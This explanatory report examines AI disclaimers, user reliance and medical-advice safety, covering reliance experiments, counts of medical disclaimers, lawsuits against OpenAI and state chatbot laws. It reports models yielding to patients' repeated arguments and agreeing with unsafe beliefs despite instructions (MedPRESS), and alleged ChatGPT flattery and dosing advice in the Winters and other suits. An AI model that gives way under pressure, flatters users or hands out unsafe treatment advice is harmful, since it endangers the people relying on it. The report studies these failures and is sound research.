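A warning that makes people suspicious of everything will lead them to reject good advice along with the bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both effects in an experiment with 400 Americans. One task was to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the other was to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants gave an answer, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made sure that good and bad advice were about equally common.

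A control group saw the plain advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third group saw advice with the words of highest model uncertainty highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group read advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

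| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

The simple disclaimer performed best, and people who saw it did better on both counts. This is the most favorable result for a generic warning, but the evidence is weak. The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed on one task (p = 0.04), but the researchers made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, and one or two results that strong would be expected by chance. It did not significantly improve that ratio on the jar task, or the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the advice to verify could only prompt them to think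 again.

The highlighting shows that general caution can lead people to reject good advice along with bad. Compared with plain advice, it led people to reject 18 percentage points more of the bad advice but to follow 14 points less of the good, although the second difference was not significant. If both figures are taken at face value and every mistake counts equally, highlighting helps only when more than 44% of the advice that people disagree with is bad. In this experiment, about half of all the advice was bad. If only a tenth of the disputed advice were bad, the same highlighting would leave people worse off.

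Researchers often make half the advice wrong so that they have enough errors to study. This favors any measure that simply makes people suspicious, and it affects most of the experiments described below.

Participants also could not tell when they had judged badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice.

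### Doubt about a particular answer

A chatbot can also express doubt within an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were correct. In one group, half the answers opened with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in another, half opened with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows the share of people's final answers that were correct.

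| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were better at resisting its wrong answers and did not reject more of its right ones. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on overall accuracy. Even with first-person doubt, people got more than half the questions wrong when the AI was wrong. People who had no AI did much better on the same questions.

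The researchers added these expressions of doubt to right and wrong answers at random, so they were not really targeted warnings. Part of the benefit appeared on answers that expressed no doubt. When the AI was wrong and sounded sure, people in the first-person group were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt. When the AI was wrong and sounded unsure, the first-person group was correct 52.0% of the time. Seeing doubt on some answers may have made people more careful with the others, which would be the opposite of the implied truth effect reported for labels on false posts. However, the impersonal group showed no such spillover, and the breakdown is based on only four wrong answers.

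Doubt expressed in the first person also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that wants people to return therefore has a commercial reason to avoid the wording that protected them best.

A chatbot's wording can greatly affect whether people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that, in tests with trivia questions, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Such phrases can help people judge when to rely on an answer only if the model sounds unsure mainly when it is wrong. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. This problem may be partly fixable. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues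 describe, matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

### Sources that few people open

Links to sources let users check answers they doubt. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult questions and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. When the chatbot was wrong, people who saw only its answer reached the correct one 21.8% of the time. Adding links raised this to 31.8%, adding an explanation without links lowered it to 17.2%, and adding both resulted in 23.1%.

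When the chatbot was right, people did best with both links and an explanation (79.9%) and less well with links alone (73.4%). The best display therefore depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot is very accurate, removing explanations to make people more careful could do more harm than good.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened links in all four tasks that offered them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source still gave a wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the links were real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages. Those who didn't open the links were wrong 76% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between people who open links and people who don't.

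Links can influence people who don't open them too. Some participants wrote that having sources made an answer seem more credible, and 29 said they went against the chatbot when it gave none. The added credibility helps when the sources are good, but links to irrelevant or invented sources could make a false answer more convincing.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). For instance, one answer about whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil included population figures that put the share closer to half. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions, which would warn users about a particular answer and show them why. But only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the particular questions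 may explain some of the difference.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a study in which 199 people answered six questions while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. A chatbot gave wrong answers to half of the questions. Participants were free to look elsewhere but still relied on wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some people checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. A notice to check important information relies on users to pick out the answers that need checking, and these participants mostly did not.

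People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm conversational style. Those who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

### Teaching people where chatbots fail

A warning can describe the kinds of cases in which a system tends to go wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested such descriptions in three kinds of task. People caught more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately, and Blanchard and colleagues consider the approach among the more promising ones. Each description had to be short, actionable and focused on common or serious failures. For example, OpenAI might warn ChatGPT Health users that the tool often underestimates the urgency of asthma attacks. The company would first have to discover that failure, and would need to revise the description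 whenever a new model changed the pattern.

Brief education can do something similar before a person asks a question. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that analyzed responses from 592 Australian ChatGPT users with no university education. Some watched an animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. All then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

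| Type of question | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, such as whether symptoms need a doctor | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Lower risk, such as what a blood test measures | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |

Both versions made people warier of the riskier questions without changing their interest in the safer ones, a selective caution that people don't learn from a generic notice. However, Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, and participants had to spend a set time on the material. Outside a trial, an educational animation competes for attention with everything else online. The lessons can also become outdated, since the team developed them between November 2023 and May 2024 around what ChatGPT could do then.

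Much longer training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

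Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. But even doctors with 20 hours of training remained vulnerable to errors in their own field, so a one-line notice is unlikely to protect most patients.

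### What single sessions leave out

Only six of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review examined checking, and only two examined skepticism. None compared a risky topic with a safer one in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people are naturally more careful when a chatbot discusses medicine than when it suggests a recipe. Studies of people using a company's chatbot for their own purposes are rare.

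Most of the trials also lasted a single session, in which the notice was part of an unfamiliar task. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to have less effect as people get used to it. Evidence from browsers, phone apps and hospitals makes that likely, but it is still an inference, and a chatbot notice differs from those warnings in ways that could matter. It doesn't interrupt users, so they don't learn to click through it, but they can overlook it from the start. As models improve, the notice will also appear more often under correct answers, which will give users more reason to ignore it.

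Chatbot companies could measure the long-run effect much as Google tested its redesigned browser warning. They could randomly assign users different notices for several months and count how often people open sources or question an answer. To learn whether the notices prevented harm, they would also need to know which answers were wrong and what people did after reading them.

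## Medical advice: vanishing disclaimers and safer answers

The notice under the chat box is the same whatever the user asks, but a chatbot can also warn users within a medical answer that it is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often chatbots did this. They collected 500 questions that people commonly type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they put each question to 17 models released since 2022, three times per model.

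| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers did become less common, but how often they appeared varied widely by model and subject. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about three fifths of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health. It added them to 13.7% of answers about emergencies and 0.3% of answers about drug safety, so disclaimers were already rare in 2022 on subjects where a wrong answer can kill quickly. The 2024 average depends almost entirely on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 added none.

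Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 34% of its answers about mammograms, and GPT-4.5 added none. But the 1.05% figure doesn't match the paper's own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 26.9% of answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin conditions. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

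Sharma and colleagues counted a disclaimer only when the model explicitly stated its limits, as in "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count advice to see a doctor. Under that rule, "This mole could be cancer, so see a dermatologist this week" has no disclaimer, while "I'm not a doctor, but this mole looks harmless" has one. If the mole is cancerous, the second answer is far more dangerous. The researchers also queried the models through developer interfaces, which don't show the ChatGPT app's standing notice. Their count therefore measures one kind of disclosure and can't show whether the answers became less safe.

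The image models that diagnosed more accurately also tended to add fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues find this worrying because even an accurate model can mislead people who take it for a doctor. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The adaptation is the useful part of the proposal, because a fixed sentence would be another generic warning, and the trial with medical students found no visible effect from one of those.

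### Answers that recommend a doctor

Chatbots that no longer describe their own limits still tell people to see a doctor. In July 2025, Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, asked four popular models 227 questions from real patients. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the person should consult a professional, and the advice was more pressing in more urgent cases. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the count by Sharma and colleagues, recommended seeing a doctor outright or urgently in 89% of its answers.

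Reis's scale runs from 1, for no caution, to 5, for advice to seek care urgently. A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" scores 2, but each answer receives only the highest score that any part of it earns, so the scale can't show how many higher-scoring answers also had a disclaimer. GPT-4o scored the answers even though it was one of the four models tested, and its agreement with human doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

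Recommending a doctor in nearly every answer has the same weakness as a generic warning. A doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. Only 27 answers in total didn't recommend a professional, so at least 91% of the models' 308 answers to the low-urgency questions did. Some recommended one only in case the symptoms got worse, which is sensible. But someone who reads "see a doctor" in every answer can't tell which symptom is serious.

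A recommendation can also get the timing wrong. ChatGPT Health advised the man with asthma to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when he needed to go to an emergency department immediately. On Reis's scale, that answer would score 4 out of 5. Counting referrals is therefore only slightly better than counting disclaimers as a way to measure safety.

The most recent count, from November 2026, covers mental health only. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described 19 cases, including depression, insomnia and anorexia, each from the perspective of a clinician, a relative and the patient. They asked 41 models from eight developers five questions about each. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% carried a disclaimer. Disclaimers appeared in 14% of answers to patients and relatives, which implies about 5% of answers to clinicians. The 11%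 figure does not necessarily mean that disclaimers have returned since 2025, because mental health was already one of the subjects where they were most common. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its mental health answers.

Flathers and colleagues also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases. When asked about one kind of treatment, such as medication, models more often named options that they rated below zero as a first choice. They usually attached conditions to these options. Such a condition works as a warning, and the reader has to notice that it may rule the treatment out. An output constraint would leave the treatment out of the answer.

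### When a correct answer does not help

A medical disclaimer asks the user to check with someone qualified, which usually means making an appointment. An appointment may cost money or take weeks to get, and many people ask a chatbot because they want to know whether they need one. They can compare the answer with a medical website, but someone who could judge which website fits their symptoms would need the chatbot less.

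More accurate answers don't fully solve the problem either. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three models, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

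| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group because many left out facts that the model needed, as patients often do when nobody asks them the right questions, and others received a correct suggestion among several but did not adopt it. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to a chatbot in similar words and received opposite advice.

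The models were from 2024 and the participants were only imagining an illness, so the gap may be different for sick people using today's models. But the gap isn't mainly caused by a lack of medical knowledge, and more knowledge alone may not close it. The second column also shows that, even on their own, these models were much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions. Judging urgency matters more for a person at home, who can't treat a brain hemorrhage but can call an ambulance.

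Benchmarks that test a model by itself miss the problems that arise between the model and the user. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and scores each reply against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67% in August 2025, and the company has released several newer models since. The score is a share of the available points, so it doesn't mean that a third of the replies were unsafe. It also doesn't show whether patients would have understood the replies and acted on them.

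### Warning the model instead of the user

A developer can also caution the model itself. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues wrote 300 short medical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. When the researchers added a brief instruction to use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty, the average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%.

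This was a far larger effect than most warnings to users have had, and it didn't require the user to do anything. The model processes the instruction every time, and repetition doesn't weaken it. But 44% is still a high rate, so the instruction often fails to constrain the model. The cases were deliberately misleading, though, and ordinary questions contain fewer invented tests.

Patients can also make a model less cautious by repeatedly arguing with it. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief and argues for it over five messages. They ran these conversations with 20 models, most of them open models that anyone can download. A doctor reviewed the safe position for every case. The table shows how often the models agreed with the unsafe belief after each message.

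| Message | What the patient does | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the belief in a question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

Almost half of the answers to the third message were noncommittal, so the dip at that point was not a recovery. In one conversation, the patient was taking two products that both contained acetaminophen, a painkiller that can destroy the liver if taken in excess. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered the first three messages safely and then gave in, despite instructions not to.

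An instruction to resist such pressure reduced unsafe agreement across the five messages from 58.0% to 43.9%. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer fell only from 92.9% to 77.8%, so the instruction often delayed the failure without preventing it. Results varied widely by model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini agreeing with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 66.1%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

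Joy and Farhan counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the dangerous belief, even if it also contained suitable cautions. Answers with warnings often did support the belief. A researcher who only counted disclaimers would have classed those answers as careful.

Few real patients argue through four scripted stages, so these rates don't estimate how often chatbots give way in ordinary use. They do show that tests of single answers, like those by Sharma and colleagues and by Reis, can make a chatbot look much safer than it is in a long conversation.

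### Is "not a doctor" enough?

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no trial has tested. He began using ChatGPT with GPT-4o in June 2024. In October he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and recommended a healthcare provider. By the following spring, according to the complaint, ChatGPT was giving him doses and treatment plans and had largely stopped recommending that he see a professional.

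In June 2025 Winters had severe dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly attributed them to a disorder of the nerves that regulate blood pressure and encouraged him to rest in his recliner. On 13 July large blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. The complaint states that his doctors blamed the clots on his lack of movement, and that smaller clots may have caused the earlier dizziness.

These allegations resemble what Joy and Farhan found in long conversations. Reis found that GPT-4o recommended a doctor outright or urgently in 88% of its answers to single questions. Sharma and colleagues had proposed studying whether a chatbot's memory of a user reduces its safety messages, and Winters's lawyers include a graph that appears to show this happening to him. But one man's conversations, as presented by his own lawyers, can't establish a general effect. Unlike the scripted patients, Winters allegedly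 asked again and again whether ChatGPT was certain that he did not need a doctor.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment. He added that blaming chatbots alone when something goes wrong with a person's care was misguided and could keep people from useful tools. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026) reproduces his statement from a CBS News report.

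The complaint calls the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes "small, meager". It claims that adequate warnings would have made Winters skeptical enough to avoid harm, and separately that the product's design was defective. His own story supports the design claim better than the warning claim. Members of his church thought he was "crazy" for not going to the hospital, and relatives urged him to seek care. If they could not persuade him, a larger notice on the screen probably would not have either. ChatGPT allegedly responded to the church members' concern by telling him he was doing something "incredibly brave". A notice can do little when the chatbot contradicts it in personal terms day after day.

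OpenAI can use the same facts to argue that Winters had plenty of warning from people who knew him. On 8 June a severe dizzy spell forced him to break off a church service, and the emergency medical workers who examined him told him he appeared stable. A court would have to decide how much of the later delay ChatGPT caused.

David Rosenthal, 39, from Washington, makes related allegations in a suit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it. No trial has tested these allegations either. If they are true, advice to consult a professional would have been little use, because Rosenthal already had a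 doctor and the alleged harm came from answers that competed with that doctor's advice.

The families of two people who died have brought similar cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a suit in which Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT recommended drug doses to him. OpenAI responded, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that Nelson had used an outdated version that is no longer available. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing a woman's anti-seizure medication.

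OpenAI's usage policies go further than its notice. As revised on 29 October 2025, they forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Tech Justice Law reads this as forbidding users to seek personalized medical advice from ChatGPT on their own. Yet less than three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which told the patients in the triage test how soon to seek care. The company describes the product as supporting medical care rather than replacing it, but a user could easily miss the difference between support and tailored advice. Such a policy is disclosure in the form of terms of use. It restricts what users may do but does not itself stop the model from answering.

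### Refusing, asking and sending people to care

Winters's lawyers want the court to order two output constraints. The first would make ChatGPT always refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, in a way users could not get around. The second would automatically end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. The lawyers argue that OpenAI can do this because ChatGPT already refuses to give instructions for making poison or to provide copyrighted song lyrics.

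Medical danger is harder to recognize than song lyrics because it depends on who is asking. Advice to rest in a recliner is harmless for one dizzy person and dangerous for another. A fixed refusal avoids this difficulty because the software only has to recognize the subject. But it would also have blocked the answer about Winters's numb thigh, which his own lawyers present as an example of ChatGPT behaving responsibly.

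Ending the conversation in an emergency is a narrower remedy, but it depends on detecting the emergency. According to the complaint, ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in over half of acute cases. That figure comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, and the errors it counts all involved asthma or a complication of diabetes. OpenAI could write rules for the conditions the tool gets wrong. For example, software could show an emergency message whenever someone reports breathlessness that an inhaler does not relieve, whatever the model's draft answer recommends.

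Such a rule should change the answer rather than end the conversation. On 10 June 2025, Winters was lying on the floor, too dizzy to stand, when he asked ChatGPT how to get back to his recliner. It allegedly gave him directions. Ending the conversation would have left him there without directions or advice to call for help.

A chatbot can also ask for missing facts before it answers. This addresses the problem Bean and colleagues found, since people often don't know which symptoms matter. Questions about chest pain, breathing and recent immobility might reveal a blood clot that the message "I feel dizzy" would not. But questions also make a chatbot seem more like a doctor. When Winters asked about a prostate test in February 2025, ChatGPT asked whether the result was his own and whether he had been tested recently. The complaint describes this as drawing out personal information and offering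 treatment instead of referring him to a physician. The objection has some force when the questions lead to a treatment plan, but much less when they only help decide how soon the person needs care.

Finally, a company can build a narrower product for health. Joy and Farhan's test included Google's general Gemma models and the MedGemma models, which are versions of Gemma adapted for medicine.

| Model | Unsafe agreement | Safe answer | Ambiguous |
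|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, small (4B) | 67.9% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| MedGemma, small (4B) | 46.2% | 20.2% | 33.6% |
| Gemma, large (27B) | 61.4% | 24.4% | 14.1% |
| MedGemma, large (27B) | 47.6% | 32.2% | 20.1% |

Medical training reduced agreement with the unsafe belief, but in the small model most of the difference was a shift to ambiguous answers, which may leave a patient no better informed. Even the large medical model agreed with the unsafe belief almost half the time. A product's medical label could therefore raise people's trust more than the training justifies.

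### What refusing would cost

People who lack a regular doctor are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice, according to a survey that Reis cites. They may not be able to follow advice to "ask a doctor." Winters turned to the internet, and eventually to ChatGPT, after several doctors largely dismissed his symptoms.

The break-even rule shows how harmful bad answers would have to be to justify refusing every health question. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of answers are harmful and that warned users catch 15% of those. Refusing every question would prevent all the harm from the chatbot's answers but would also withhold every good one. It would do better than a warning only if a harmful answer did more than about 58 times as much harm as a good answer does good. For the constraint in the earlier example, which blocked 5% of good answers, that ratio had to be only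 a little over three.

Refusal looks better where errors are common. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of Xiao and colleagues' high-risk questions about breathing, and at that rate the ratio falls to about 14. But good answers to those questions are unusually valuable, because they may persuade someone to go to the hospital. A refusal keeps most of that value only if it tells the person to seek emergency care.

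The rule should count only what a chatbot adds to the sources people would otherwise use. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots added nothing measurable, which suggests that those participants would have lost little if the chatbots had refused to answer. But the participants were in Britain, with access to the internet and a public health service, and the result may not hold for someone with neither a doctor nor a good medical website in their language. The trial also used models that are now two years old.

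Tests such as MedPRESS can't measure how many good answers a constraint blocks, because every patient in them holds an unsafe belief. A model that rejected whatever patients proposed would score very well. To measure this, a developer also has to test the model on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller.

Models already withhold some detail from the public. Flathers and colleagues found that many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion, but gave patients and relatives simpler and more hedged advice about the same case. The clinician's questions differed from the others mainly in wording, and the models could not check who was asking, so anyone who copies a clinician's style may get the fuller answer. The simpler advice may protect people who would misread a technical answer, but it also gives less detail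 to a parent who has managed a child's illness for ten years.

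## State laws on therapy, companions and licensed advice

In 2025, Utah let companies offer therapy chatbots if they tell users the product is AI and protect what users write. The same year, Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), also called HB 452, covers chatbots whose conversations resemble those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The law applies only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It does not cover apps that only play scripted meditations.

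A chatbot covered by the law must disclose that it is AI and not human before the first use, whenever a user returns after more than a week, and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell users' messages or use them to decide which other companies' products to advertise. The state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

HB 452 also gives suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of breaking its licensing rules, for example by practicing therapy without a license. To use this defense, a supplier must have filed a written safety policy with the division and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the chatbot responds to an acute risk of physical harm, and how the supplier puts users' safety ahead of profit. It must also describe regular testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk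 than therapy with a licensed human. This standard is demanding and hard to apply, since a supplier would first need to know how often human therapy harms people.

These safeguards are optional, since a supplier that files no policy loses the defense but does not violate HB 452. Utah therefore requires the disclosure but only encourages the output constraints. The defense also applies only to actions under the licensing rules, so it would not stop an injured user from suing on other grounds.

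The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, or HB 1806, bans people and companies from offering therapy without a licensed professional. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, after a hearing. Therapists may use AI for billing, scheduling and notes. If the software works from a recording or transcript of a session, they need the client's written consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts.

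Nevada passed a similar ban the same year. According to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, the law bars AI systems from providing mental healthcare or claiming they can, with fines of up to $15,000.

### The gap for general chatbots

Neither Utah's law nor Illinois's clearly covers a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, although people also talk to such chatbots about depression and anxiety. Whether Utah's law applies depends on what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can do. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist, but someone who has discussed their depression with it for months might reasonably think it can help. Illinois exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of these, though the exemption fits a book much better than a program that replies to each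 person individually.

Whether a chatbot breaks the Illinois law therefore depends heavily on how it is marketed. A company that develops a chatbot with clinicians and calls it therapy breaks the law, while a company whose general chatbot has the same conversations might not if it makes no such claim. The law also bars therapists from letting a chatbot counsel clients between sessions, even under supervision, but the clients can open ChatGPT on their own. If specialized products are safer than general chatbots, the ban could push some people toward the less safe option. How much safer they are is uncertain, since even the medical models in Joy and Farhan's test often agreed with unsafe beliefs.

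Utah covers some of the gap with a second, lighter law, SB 226. It requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when someone asks or when an interaction is "high-risk", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. This includes interactions in which the system collects sensitive information and the user faces a significant medical, legal or financial decision. A supplier that discloses clearly from the start gets a safe harbor. A Utah user who asks a general chatbot about panic attacks may therefore be entitled to a notice, but this law does not make the answer safer.

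General consumer protection law applies whether or not a company calls its product therapy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states used such laws to sue OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

### Reminders that a companion is not human

Companion chatbots keep up a social relationship with the user, often as a friend or romantic partner. New York and California passed laws on them in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* describes New York's two main duties as reminding users that they are not talking to a human and responding when users talk about suicide. California's law, SB 243, has versions of both. The table compares the two states' laws with Utah's law and Article 50 of the European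 Union's AI Act.

| Law | When users must learn that the chatbot is AI or not human | Response to talk of suicide |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2025) | At least once a day, and in chats that last more than three hours | Detect it and direct the user to crisis services |
| California SB 243 | At least every three hours for known minors; for others, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Follow a protocol that prevents content about suicide or self-harm and refers the user to crisis services |
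| Utah HB 452 | Before first use, after a week away, and when the user asks | Only as part of the optional safety policy |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | None in this article |

The reminder is a form of disclosure, while the duties concerning suicide change what the system does. New York's duty is milder, because a referral to a crisis line is like a targeted warning, which the user can ignore. California's also requires the operator to keep the chatbot from producing harmful content, which is an output constraint. Both duties depend on detection, which can fail, as it did with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner. But a detector can respond five minutes into a conversation, whereas the reminder appears every three hours whether or not anything is wrong.

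Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in February 2026 that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their paper. The two researchers cite studies in which people became strongly attached to companion chatbots they knew weren't human, so a reminder would tell them nothing new. People also confide in chatbots partly because they believe something nonhuman won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to the chatbot, so a reminder could even deepen the attachment.

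The argument that reminders do harm starts from another finding, that people who get emotional support from a chatbot are also saddened by knowing it isn't human. Reminding a lonely person of this may make them feel lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in extreme cases a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts, and they mention a young person who wrote in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality.

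The claim that users already know they are talking to a chatbot is much better supported than the claim that reminders hurt them. The claim of harm is inferred from how attached users feel, and a single message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, as Michigan State University (2026) reports. They also want research on when a chatbot should withhold reminders, but they don't propose abandoning them. New York's schedule doesn't allow a chatbot to withhold a reminder, even though the law already requires operators to detect the most distressed users.

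*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a similar doubt. If most people don't find AI very companionable, repeated reminders have little to correct and may harm the minority who find real support in it. The paper presents this as a possibility rather than a result.

### What experiments on the notice found

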